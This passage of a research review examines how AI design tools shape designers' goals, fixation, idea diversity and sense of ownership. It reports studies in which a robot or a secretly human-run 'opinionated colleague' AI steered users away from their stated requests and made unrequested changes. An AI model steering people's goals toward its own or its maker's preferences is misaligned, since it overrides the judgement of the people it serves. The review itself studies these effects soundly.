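In an experiment with 51 people, this approach improved the team's performance compared with a robot that always followed the user's preference, and trust in the robot stayed high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) attributes the improvement to the large number of users who adapted to the robot, and reports comparable trust ratings for the two approaches. So people can trust a machine just as much when it has led them to change their goal as when it has followed them. A robot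 can have a physical reason to steer the user, such as a bottle being too heavy to lift, but a game level or a poster seldom has one correct version. A design tool that worked this way would therefore often steer designers towards its maker's taste.

*GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It presents a Figma plug-in for apps whose screens an AI generates on demand, so the designer can't check every screen in advance. She corrects a sample screen, and the plug-in uses her correction to update its reference screens, written guidelines and scoring model. The paper describes this as moving the AI's output towards a judgement that the designer already holds but can't fully put into words. In the model above, this assumption means that p is 0.

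In a blind comparison, the study's 12 practitioners preferred screens from the AI they had adapted over screens from a strong alternative. This shows that the AI matched their taste at the end. Their taste could also have changed while they edited the AI's screens, and the screens they corrected became part of the standard for later ones. The task probably limited this drift, because participants had a fixed reference: they were matching existing designs from a public library.

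### OptiMuse, the "opinionated colleague"

An AI can also try to change the request itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) began *Understanding Nonlinear Collaboration between Human and AI Agents* by watching 12 designers revise graphic designs in pairs, without AI. In 34 of 36 cases, the designers needed more than one round to settle and satisfy the request. Some changes to the request only corrected its wording. One designer asked for a new colour scheme but had meant to emphasise the important parts. The same designer also noticed new things to change while talking to a partner.

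The researchers then compared two systems by asking another 12 people to improve the colours and text formatting of prepared designs. One system imitated Microsoft's Copilot for PowerPoint, carrying out each command and returning a single result. The other, OptiMuse, discussed the request with the user, then offered three alternatives to choose between or combine.

A human designer secretly wrote the replies for both systems, and no participant voiced suspicion. For OptiMuse, the designer had instructions to suggest changes beyond what the user had asked for, question conflicting commands, and remind users when their requirements had changed. For instance, if a user had wanted a darker background and now wanted a warmer one, the designer might ask whether to make it both darker and warmer.

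Some participants were pleased that OptiMuse had reshaped their initial objectives. P8 was surprised when it questioned a command, but tried its suggestion and liked at least one of the results. P5 said it was like "having an opinionated colleague" and supposed there must be reasons behind whatever it produced. (P5 meant that it had views of its own, not an assigned side like the assistants in the essay experiments.)

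When Copilot made a change participants hadn't asked for, such as putting a gradient on titles that should have been white, they saw it as an annoying mistake, but when OptiMuse did so, they tried to see the merits of the result. The same person was behind both systems, so a difference in design skill can't explain this. The discussion and choice of alternatives in OptiMuse probably made participants more willing to consider changes they hadn't requested. P5 assumed there must be good reasons for such changes, which is risky because people could make the same assumption about a bad suggestion.

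Others found the conversation a waste of time. Some learned to skip it by typing the phrase that triggered the images right after their command. Leaving out one participant who finished unusually quickly, people spent an average of 1,292 seconds on a task with OptiMuse and 747 with Copilot. Each written reply took about two minutes, which probably contributed to the longer times. Still, four of the 12 participants gave up on tasks with Copilot because they had lost confidence that it could understand them.

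The study is better evidence of how people respond to a designer they believe is an AI than of what AI could do in 2024. Today's models could probably play the designer's part, and much faster. The participants worked on designs the researchers had prepared, so they had less reason to defend the originals than if they had made them. Most of the bold changes Zhou and colleagues list, such as moving from a dark background to a white one, are changes of style. The study doesn't show whether an AI colleague could persuade someone to give up the purpose of her own project.

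### The roles people give an AI partner

How far a designer accommodates an AI may depend on what she takes it to be. Guzdial and colleagues identified four roles that designers gave Morai Maker:

- A friend was company, and working with it was mainly for fun.
- A collaborator was an equal partner, which designers expected to contribute ideas that fitted with their own.
- A student was supposed to follow the designer's rules.
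- A manager gave instructions or judged the work.

Many of the designers who changed their work to suit the AI treated it as a manager. P4, for example, began by asking whether it could evaluate him, and later decided to "follow along with what it suggested". The program had no setting for any of these roles, and designers moved between them during a session. Someone who tends to defer may also be more likely to see the AI as a manager, so seeing it that way could be a result of deference as well as a cause.

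After using OptiMuse and Copilot, six of the 12 participants wanted an AI colleague. Three wanted an executor that followed their instructions, two wanted an optimiser that improved the design by itself, and one wanted an expert. The participants had just worked with what seemed to be a capable AI colleague, which may have made that role more attractive.

How continuously designers use the AI may also affect who leads the process. *When Designers Sweat* (Cavallin and Spagnol, 2026) cites a 2022 workshop in which Figoli, Rampino and Mattioli found that with continuous use, the AI drove the process and acted as a "bossy groupmate". With intermittent use, people stayed in charge and treated the AI as an expert that supplied variety.

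People revise these roles as they gain experience. *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026) describes earlier research by Lawton and colleagues on Reframer, a system in which a person and an AI draw at the same time. Its users alternated between treating it as a collaborator and as a tool, partly because a feature that helped at one point got in the way at another. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters over a longer period. They first believed that AI undermines human creativity, then valued it for meeting deadlines, and later regarded it as a collaborator, but they still resisted letting tools dominate the creative process.

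A designer can adapt a great deal to an AI without changing her goal. *Vibe to Code* (2026) compares four experienced interface designers who worked successfully with AI and one who didn't. The four treated the AI as a source of drafts, blamed their own wording when it failed, and changed their approach. The fifth thought "It should understand me", blamed the AI's ability, and didn't change strategy. The comparison can't show that attitude made the difference, because it covers only five people and the fifth used AI just two or three times a month. But it does suggest that some of what looks like giving way to an AI is only learning to word requests so that it produces what the designer wants.

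### Professionals with an hour to work

Designers under time pressure have less chance to learn how to prompt an AI well, so they may change what they request instead. Cavallin and Spagnol gave 16 professional designers 60 minutes to develop a concept for an immersion blender, using the AI tools they preferred. Each had to produce a general view, a technical detail and a picture of a hand using the blender. The brief named no brand or target customer, so the designers had to set many constraints themselves.

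The researchers recorded the designers' screens and counted "communication loops", in which a designer kept rewording a prompt to get the result she wanted. The loops occurred only during image generation. Three expert judges scored the finished concepts out of five. Designers with zero or one loop averaged 4.0 or higher, while those with four or more averaged 3.1.

The loops may be partly a symptom of other problems. P16, who had more than five, was using a free image tool that made it hard to keep the blender consistent across views. Avoiding loops also did not guarantee a good concept, since two of the four designers with none scored only 3.2 and 3.6.

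When the tools failed, some designers switched to a different concept or gave up on visual details. Most of them probably still wanted something better and had run out of time, as 14 of the 16 spent little or no time on final refinement, though a screen recording would make this look like a change of goal. The designers rated their satisfaction with their final concepts at only 2.73 out of 5 on average, and they should have been happier if they had come to want what the tools could draw.

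Five designers used AI mainly to check and question their ideas, and their satisfaction averaged 3.2. The ten who also generated images with it averaged 2.3, although the judges rated the looks of their concepts 1.1 points higher. The paper also reports that the image group scored 0.7 points lower on meeting the requirements, but the individual scores don't support this. Thirteen of the 16 designers received full marks for requirements and the rest received 3 or 4, so the groups could differ by at most 0.2 points.

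Conversation with a chatbot may have changed some designers' criteria. P2 was asking how to clean the blender when "the light bulb went on a bit", and P2 discovered an aspect of the design they hadn't considered. The idea came partly from P2's own question, not only from the AI. P6 was less critical, and regarded ChatGPT as "a professional voice", admitting, "I don't question the information that actually arrives." The study didn't record the designers' goals beforehand, so it can't show how often such conversations changed them.

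### When designers report a changed intention

In the poster study reported in *ToMigo*, one participant, P9, described a change of goal. After seeing the system's first design, P9 decided that the original idea of a bar on the beach was neither beautiful nor realistic, and accepted the system's design. P9 was happy with the change and later explained that "finally my intention became expressing a relaxing atmosphere". This looks like a real goal shift, because P9 had turned against the original idea and would presumably have refused even a finished version of it. However, P9 described the change from memory, and there was no comparison with someone sketching the same poster without AI.

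Some reported changes of view are changes in factual belief. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) describes an AI that suggests design settings and explains its reasons. One participant wanted to raise user ratings and was trying to ignore revenue. The participant learned from the AI's explanation that its suggestion also increased advertising, and then realised that more advertising "didn't hurt user ratings as much as I thought it would".

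This person could care about user ratings as much as before and still accept more adverts, having learned that adverts lower ratings less than expected. Similarly, if the designer in the bracket example found that the better-looking bracket weighed only 5 grams more, not 30, she would be even more willing to choose it, but the most weight she would accept for each extra point of looks would be the same. Researchers who inferred her priorities from her choices alone could wrongly conclude that her goals had changed.

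People can also ignore a goal that software proposes. *Baba is Y'all* (Charity, Khalifa and Togelius, 2020) presents a website where people design levels for Baba is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The site tracks which combinations of rules nobody has used yet and suggests them to designers, starting with the simplest. An AI can also alter or generate levels.

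Charity, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Baba is Y'all 2.0*, asked people to make levels with a redesigned version of the tool and analysed 76 valid responses. Only 6.6% of participants started from a suggested combination, while 88.2% started from a blank map, though these groups may overlap because some people made more than one level. About 71% of the levels involved no AI. The researchers point out that participants had no incentive to accept a suggestion and that most had never played the game. The AI's edits could also destroy structures a person was still building.

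Designers using Morai Maker also rejected nearly half of the AI's additions, but the AI put each addition directly into the level, so they had to delete it or work with it. People designing Baba is You levels could avoid the suggested goals by starting with a blank map. This difference may be why several of the Morai Maker designers changed their plans to fit the AI's additions, though the two studies also differed in their games, participants and AI quality.

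## How AI output affects the range of ideas and personal style

The studies of shared editing followed one person working with one program, but many designers use the same program. In Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's survey, nearly all the designers who used AI to define a problem said they used ChatGPT. Such software could lead one designer to explore fewer directions than she would have alone, or lead many designers to produce similar work, and either effect can occur without the other.

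In an invented example, a scale from 0 to 10 describes how ornate a lamp is, and two designers each sketch three lamps.

| | Designer A's lamps | Designer B's lamps | Range of each designer | Gap between their averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 6 |
| With AI | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 2 |

With AI, each designer covers twice the range, so both could truthfully report that the tool had broadened their thinking. But their lamps never overlapped before, and now both designers make lamps at 4 and 6. Each has less of a personal style as a result, and a client would find it harder to tell whose lamp was whose.

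*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) similarly distinguishes researchers' measures of a person's own set of ideas from their measures of how distinctive her ideas are within a population. A result on one kind of measure provides little information about the other.

### The chatbot-avatar experiment

Design fixation is an unintended attachment to features of an example or early idea, which narrows what the designer tries. For instance, a team whose first idea is an electric bus may discuss only electric vehicles and overlook bicycles. Researchers usually study fixation by showing people an example and counting how many of its features they copy. In Jansson and Smith's 1991 experiments, people who saw an example produced about as many designs as those who hadn't, but their designs resembled it more.

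Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to an image generator in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. They recruited 60 people with some visual design experience, mainly through student networks, and gave them 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as possible for a kind, loving, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers tracked. Twenty people had no aid, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023.

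The fixation score was the share of the 14 features that reappeared in a sketch. To measure variety, two raters who didn't know the conditions sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar designs. Participants whose sketches fell into more groups scored higher. A sketch's originality was the share of other participants who had no sketch in the same group. The table converts the estimates from the paper's statistical models into ordinary units.

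| Measure | No aid | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features in a typical sketch, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Number of sketches | (baseline) | 39% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Variety | (baseline) | about a third lower | about a quarter lower |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

There is strong evidence that Midjourney increased fixation, but Google Images increased it nearly as much, with a difference of about a quarter of a feature per sketch. Google Images also reduced the number and variety of ideas more than Midjourney did. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment but reverses this result, saying that people using Midjourney had fewer and less varied ideas than people using Google Images.

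People drew fewer sketches with Midjourney, but the probability that the effect was negative was only 76%. The drop disappeared once the researchers accounted for time spent sketching, so it probably occurred because writing prompts and looking at pictures used up some of the 20 minutes.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the effects on originality negligible, but their measure could have missed a larger effect because it compared each participant with everyone in the experiment rather than only with others who had the same aid. If all 20 Midjourney users had drawn an identical robot that nobody else drew, each would have matched 19 of the 59 other participants and still scored 0.68.

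### Fixation displacement

The prompts help to explain why people who used Midjourney still stayed close to the example. The 20 users wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words. About 44% of the prompts contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 57% mentioned a robot or chatbot. Midjourney produced what they asked for, and 44% of its images showed humanoid robots similar to the example.

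Sketches tended to contain more of the example's features when the AI images that came just before them did (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that people copied the images, since someone already thinking about robots would both ask for an image of one and draw one. But one participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

Some participants moved away from the example robot but then stayed close to the images Midjourney showed them. One typed "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then made three similar sketches that closely resembled the images on the screen. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement, because the fixation has moved from the given example to the AI's output. The fixation score can't detect this shift. The goddess sketches share only a few features with the robot, such as eyes and a mouth, so they count as relatively free of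 fixation.

Displacement is hard to distinguish from developing a good idea. Someone who draws three versions of a face may be stuck, or may have decided that a face suits a caring chatbot better than a robot does. Researchers could help separate the two by showing the person a finished alternative, such as a friendly dragon. Someone who was only fixated might take it up at once, whereas someone whose goal had shifted would still want the face. Researchers could also check for copying by comparing each sketch with the images its maker saw and with those another participant saw.

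### Newer tools and contrary results

Midjourney V4 is several generations old, and nobody appears to have exactly repeated the avatar experiment with a current tool. The most similar study found partly opposite results. In *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education*, Xia, Qi and Jin (2026) randomly assigned 45 industrial design students to work with no tool, Pinterest or Midjourney. Each student had 160 minutes to design a wooden toy that would give older adults mental exercise. Ten experts rated the sketches without knowing which group they came from.

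The experts gave the Midjourney group the highest scores for originality and the lowest for usability and feasibility. Pinterest users made the most practical toys but borrowed more literally from their reference images. The students without a tool mostly produced simple geometric toys that resembled ones already on sale. Designers working without AI therefore still draw on examples, because they remember the products they have seen.

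This result contradicts the avatar experiment less directly than it seems to. Xia and colleagues mention no example for students to copy. They also asked for only one finished concept, so they couldn't measure how many directions each student explored. The students' records suggest that Midjourney users explored less than Pinterest users, since they revised their prompts less and relied more on single images. The experts judged how original each toy seemed but didn't compare the 15 Midjourney toys with one another for similarity.

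Other recent studies have found more novelty with AI. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people designed social media adverts for a research group, once with generative AI and once without. Five members of the research group and 155 online volunteers rated the adverts made with AI as more creative and unconventional, but no more useful. The research group thought the AI adverts fitted its brand no better, and criticised some as too busy. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) compared AI-generated images with curated images and no images. When designers were developing their ideas, the AI images increased novelty and elaboration, while the curated images helped people resolve the design. The canopies that people made with a generative CAD tool were also more aesthetically diverse.

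Both sets of findings could be right, because an image can look new to a judge and still keep its maker fixed on one idea. Designers told Lin and colleagues that AI images looked "too complete" to build on, so they could only accept or discard them. To address this, the researchers built Inkspire, a tool that turns each generated image back into a faint sketch under the designer's canvas. People made many more sketches with Inkspire than with another AI tool, but the study had no condition without AI.

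In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi and two co-authors tried a similar approach with nine students who designed mascots. When students prompted the software with a drawing, it returned deliberately rough pictures. Drawn prompts tended to lead to more ideas than typed ones, but the evidence on variety and originality was inconclusive. This study also had no condition without AI.

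### Whether people notice the repetition

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney. In interviews after the half-hour task, seven said they noticed repetition or similarity in ChatGPT's ideas, and eight in Midjourney's. Participant P9 kept getting words such as "modular" and "sensors", even for a chair based on a yoga ball. When P4 asked for a soft, cosy, cloud-themed chair, ChatGPT described sleek technology offices, apparently by association with cloud computing.

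The interviewer had asked the designers directly whether they noticed any repetition, which made it easy to say yes. Noticing it didn't change what most of them did. Nearly all pasted ChatGPT's text straight into Midjourney, and only two edited the prompts it wrote. But P8, who had six years' experience, thought ChatGPT relied too much on futuristic features such as LED lights, so he rejected all its proposals and developed his own.

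These designers described repetition in the software's output, and people may find repetition harder to spot in their own work. Participants in the avatar experiment said they had tried not to copy the example robot, but their fixation scores don't suggest that they succeeded.

Chen and colleagues also compared the 96 chairs with 105 entries from the Red Dot design competition. About 68% of the distinct keywords in ChatGPT's descriptions appeared only there, compared with 78% for the Red Dot entries. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because both collections contain the same 86 shared keywords, so the one with the longer list automatically gets the higher percentage. The Midjourney chairs were also more alike in shape, colour and texture, but ten novices with half an hour would probably produce less varied chairs than professional competition entrants even without AI.

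### Similarity between people

Most of the evidence that AI makes different people's work alike comes from writing. For an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, and others could get up to five three-sentence story ideas from an AI model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but those stories were more similar to one another. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found in 2024 that ideas people generated with ChatGPT were closer in meaning to one another than ideas generated without it.

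An experiment by Lee and Chung is closer to product design, though its participants described their ideas in words. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that Meincke and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, counting an idea as unique if no other idea in the set overlapped with it in meaning. When people invented toys, 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. This was the most extreme result among the tasks, which also included gifts and new uses for household objects.

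*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies. People working with AI were slightly more creative than people working alone (effect size 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (−0.86). The diversity figure comes from only six comparisons in four studies, all using text. One of the four compares stories by people with stories by 60 language models, and doesn't seem to involve people working with AI. The diversity effect stays negative whichever comparison the researchers leave out, so it is more certain that diversity fell than by how much.

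The effect also depends on how many people use the AI and what they use it for. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected 2,200 short stories and 2,200 scientific hypotheses, such as explanations for stars disappearing one by one. They defined diversity as the average difference between two pieces picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, diversity is:

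D(x) = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

Here H is the average difference between two pieces made by people working alone, A is the average for two pieces made with AI, and B is the average for one of each. The multipliers are the chances of picking each kind of pair. If half the people use AI, a quarter of the pairs have no AI pieces, a quarter have two, and half have one.

Suppose H is 0.60 and A is 0.40, so pieces made with AI are more alike than unassisted ones, and B is 0.70 because AI work differs a lot from unassisted work. Diversity rises from 0.60 to 0.625 when a quarter of people use AI, returns to 0.60 when half do, and falls to 0.40 when everyone does. It rises at first because the AI pieces differ from the unassisted work, then falls as similar AI pieces make up more of the pool. A study with only a few AI users could therefore find that AI increases diversity, even if diversity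 would fall once everyone used it.

In the experiment, diversity fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. It held up best when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final piece. Even when everyone used AI this way, their hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less diverse. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the piece, diversity was lower in both tasks.

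*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) suggests a reason. When editing stories, people more often removed or transformed elements, while AI agents tended to keep and elaborate existing ones. But *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of people writing metaphors, found the opposite of Nguyen's pattern, as the loss occurred mainly when the AI supplied the ideas. This may be because a metaphor leaves its writer little to add once she has the idea, but the same is true of a one-sentence hypothesis. The participants working on hypotheses and stories could also request new ideas at any time, which may have given them more varied starting points.

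The disagreement matters for design because image generators usually produce the finished picture. If variety depends on who produces the final work, a designer who draws a chatbot's idea herself will keep more of her own style than one who has Midjourney render her own idea. If it depends more on where the idea comes from, the reverse could be true. Nobody seems to have tested this with drawings.

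Nguyen and colleagues reduced the loss by using five models and a range of personas instead of one model. In most settings this made the work more diverse, and several of the curves peaked when only some people used AI, as in the invented example. However, they simulated the adoption rates by mixing finished pieces from separate groups, so nobody saw anyone else's work.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks of writers over repeated rounds and measured how diverse their writing was. Networks that mixed people and AI began about as diverse as human-only networks and finished as the most diverse, while AI-only networks became less diverse. The result fits the idea that people and AI contribute different things, and it suggests that similarity won't necessarily keep growing once AI enters a field.

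### What remains when the AI is gone

If using the same generator changes designers' habits or taste, some of the similarity in their work should remain after they stop using it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for this lasting effect in 61 university students over a week. Every day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product, such as virtual reality glasses. Half of them used GPT-4 from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without it on the first and seventh days, and again in a follow-up on day 30.

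Students with ChatGPT did better while they had it, but their advantage mostly disappeared on day 7. The similarity of their ideas lasted longer. On the first day, the average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the group without it. On day 30, when both groups listed uses for a sponge without help, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other.

This is a small difference on one task. The reported significance level may also overstate its certainty, because the 465 pairs come from only 31 people, each of whom appears in 30 pairs. If several students had picked up the same kind of answer from ChatGPT, they could have raised the average considerably. For day 30, the paper's text reports no difference in novelty between the groups, but one of its tables shows a significant difference.

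Even if the after-effect is real, listing uses for a sponge doesn't measure personal style. The students may have remembered some categories of answer without any change in what they liked. Fu and colleagues tested the advert designers' creative thinking after each session and found no broad change after 25 minutes with AI, but such a short session couldn't show what years of use might do.

There seems to be no comparable study of drawing or product design. Researchers could collect hand-drawn work from a group of designers, then give half of them an image generator for several months. Both halves would then draw by hand again, and strangers would try to match each designer's new drawings to the old ones. If the strangers succeeded less often for the designers who had used the generator, the tool would have changed those designers' styles in a way that lasted after they stopped using it.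 The researchers would still need to ask the designers which of their drawings they preferred, since people can pick up habits they dislike.

### Trends, teachers and image search

Designers copied one another long before image generators existed. Petra took her geometry from Quist, fashions spread through magazines, and anyone who searches for "modern chair" sees much the same chairs. People using AI produce more similar work than people working unaided, but this doesn't show that AI is worse than the influences it replaces.

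Most similarity studies can't address this objection because they compared AI users only with people working alone. Doshi and Hauser didn't give writers story ideas from a human author, and Liu and colleagues didn't give students a book of examples. The evidence of topic narrowing from the essay experiments has a similar limitation, although one of the later attitude experiments included a group that read the AI's arguments as a list.

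The visual studies are better in this respect. The avatar and toy experiments both included image search, and the 2026 study compared AI with curated images. Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, in which 14 pairs of employees designed party invitations with image search and with an image generator. The generator supported broader exploration but gave people less precise control. Together, these results don't show that AI narrows a designer's ideas more than image search does, and search did worse on several measures.

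Only the avatar experiment also measured how often different people had the same idea. Originality differed by 0.02 between Midjourney and Google Images, so each Midjourney sketch shared its group with about one more person out of 59. None of the studies compared AI with a teacher or a trend.

A popular image generator can influence students in many studios, while each studio has its own teacher, so we might expect AI to make work more similar even if it affects each person no more than a teacher would. But the stories and hypotheses became more varied when people drew on several models, so the similarity may come more from sharing a source than from using AI. If the same holds for images, students who all browse one Pinterest board could produce more similar work than students who use five different generators.

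## Ownership and the feeling of control

A designer whose work has come to resemble other people's may still feel that it is entirely hers. This feeling is called psychological ownership, and people can have it about an idea or a drawing as well as a house. In the standard theory, set out in *The State of Psychological Ownership* (2003), Pierce, Kostova and Dirks trace the feeling to people's desire to have an effect on the world, to express who they are, and to have a place of their own. It usually develops through controlling the thing, knowing it intimately, and investing oneself in it.

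A furniture maker who has spent a month on a chair has chosen its proportions, knows why one leg is thicker than the others, and has given up evenings to sand it. Someone who types a line into an image generator and keeps the first picture has done very little of this.

### Ownership, credit and legal rights

Psychological ownership is different from legal ownership, authorship credit and felt control. A designer at the company that uses AdScoreAI would not normally hold the copyright in her adverts or be credited for them, but she may still feel that a good one is hers. She may also feel that she directed the work, even if the score determined most of her choices. OpenAI's terms in 2023 gave users full rights over the text and images they generated, so a person could legally own a picture without feeling that it was hers.

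*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared how people felt about a text with the credit they claimed for it. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York and uploaded them to a blog-style website. They wrote one postcard themselves, edited up to 30 words of one written by GPT-3, chose one from three that GPT-3 had written, and were given one without any say in it. They then rated, on a scale from "me" to "AI", who had controlled each postcard's content and who it should belong to.

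Participants mostly thought the AI postcards should belong to the AI. Yet for each of the three methods that used AI, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author or co-author, and most put only their own name. Seventeen thought labelling AI text should not be compulsory. One described the AI as simply a way to express what the writer had in mind.

Signing a postcard may not be much of a claim to authorship, since people also sign shop-bought birthday cards whose verses they didn't write. The mismatch between ownership and declared authorship also occurs with human ghostwriters. In a second study, with 96 people, some of the postcards supposedly came from a human ghostwriter. When participants thought the ghostwriter was human, they were more likely to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, and the mismatch was larger.

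People felt more in control when they edited a postcard than when they chose or received one, but they didn't feel significantly more ownership. Draxler and colleagues conclude that influence over a text increases ownership, and people who felt more in control did rate the text as more their own. But after accounting for the method, ten extra points of control on a 100-point scale went with only about two extra points of ownership. The question about whom the text *should* belong to is also ambiguous, because people could answer it based on what they thought was fair rather than how they felt.

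For half of the participants, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the person's own writing. The fine-tuned model's postcards were closer to that person's style, but the researchers detected no difference in how strongly participants felt the postcards were their own. With 15 people per group, the study had too few participants to rule out a small effect. An image generator trained on a designer's portfolio might likewise imitate her well without making her feel that the pictures are hers.

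### Longer prompts

People can contribute more to AI-generated work by writing longer prompts. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked people for stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Each participant wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 for the others, with a different required prompt length each time. The table shows average ownership on a scale from 1 to 7 for the 31 people in the first experiment and the 34 in the second.

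| How the participant worked | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | – |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| Wrote the story alone | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Most three-word prompts were just the nouns the researchers had supplied, so the low score of 1.80 came from people who had contributed almost nothing. With longer prompts, participants added plot details, and the stories matched what they had written more closely. Ownership stopped rising once the prompt was about as long as the story.

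Effort can't fully explain these scores. In the first experiment, people writing the longest prompts used almost as many words as they did for a story of their own (160 on average, against 171). They spent about 8.4 minutes instead of 9.5 and found the task about as mentally demanding. Yet they rated their ownership 1.7 points lower. Many had in effect written a story, which the software then replaced with a slightly different one.

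A long prompt doesn't always require much investment from the designer, either. The novices who designed office chairs mostly let ChatGPT write theirs.

Joshi and Vogel also tried to encourage longer prompts. In a third experiment, with 156 people, some had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds if their prompt was short. This raised the average length from 35 words to about 75. The researchers didn't measure ownership this time, so it isn't clear whether words that people add to avoid a delay make the story feel more like theirs.

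### Goals written by an AI

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI writes goals that people then have to pursue. In early 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to write three personal goals themselves or to receive three that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. People who received goals had to retype them word for word, so that both groups did some typing.

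All the goals were supposed to meet the common SMART checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). Another AI model scored the AI's goals higher on this checklist, and human raters who checked a sample of 90 goals also found the AI's better. Two weeks later, 332 participants returned and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each goal.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals |
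|---|---|---|
| Quality on the SMART checklist (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Expected difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The result for confidence surprised the researchers, who had predicted that better-formed goals would make people at least as confident. People who wrote their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember them by. The difference in ownership statistically accounted for most or all of the gaps in commitment, importance and confidence, and for 32% of the gap in action. Quality on the checklist accounted for none of the first three gaps.

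The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low general confidence in their abilities than among people with high confidence. Chi and colleagues point out that people with low confidence are also the most likely to ask an AI for help. The same might apply to novice designers, although the experiment didn't include any.

Chi and colleagues attribute the motivational gap to authorship, because writing a goal makes a person think about what matters to her. But the AI also chose what the goals were about, based only on a short reflection on the past year, while people writing their own goals could use everything they knew about their lives. Participants rated importance by how much they agreed with "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want", and those with the AI's goals agreed much less. Some may have felt no ownership of a goal because they didn't want it. People writing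 their own could also pick something they were already doing, which would make it easier to report progress two weeks later.

The researchers measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, and they argue that this settles whether ownership affected action or the reverse. The timing doesn't rule out a common cause, because a goal that suits someone badly would reduce both their sense of ownership and their likelihood of acting. A cleaner test would let everyone choose the subjects of their goals and vary only who worded them. It would also include a human coach who words some of the goals, since people might feel just as little ownership of goals that a stranger wrote.

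The results are partly reassuring for anyone worried that AI will give people new goals. Participants did not readily adopt goals that the software simply gave them. They still acted on an average of 1.43 of the three goals, perhaps because some matched what they already wanted. A designer who copies a chatbot's problem statement is in a similar position, but she usually has a client and a deadline, so she will probably act on the statement whether or not it feels like hers.

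### Sliders that did nothing

Participants in Chi and colleagues' experiment knew they had no say in the goals they received. But people can feel in control even when they have little influence. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, gave each of 18 writers, half of them professionals, one of three AI writing programs for 15 minutes. All three programs continued the writer's text in the same way. One had a chat window and another had a single sparkling button. The third had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, but these controls had no effect on the output.

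P6, who had the sliders, said that she felt better with more control over her work and that flexibility made users more confident. P17 turned down the verbosity and creativity and noticed that little changed. Carrera and colleagues conclude that the illusion of control made some people feel more in control. Only six people used the sliders, and P6 was speaking partly about tools in general, so the study shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

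P1, a novelist and playwright, explained ownership with a story about pancake mix in the 1950s. Customers felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg, which the mix didn't need. When a designer changes the colour of a generated lamp, the change might likewise only make her feel that the lamp is hers, or the colour might be what matters most to her.

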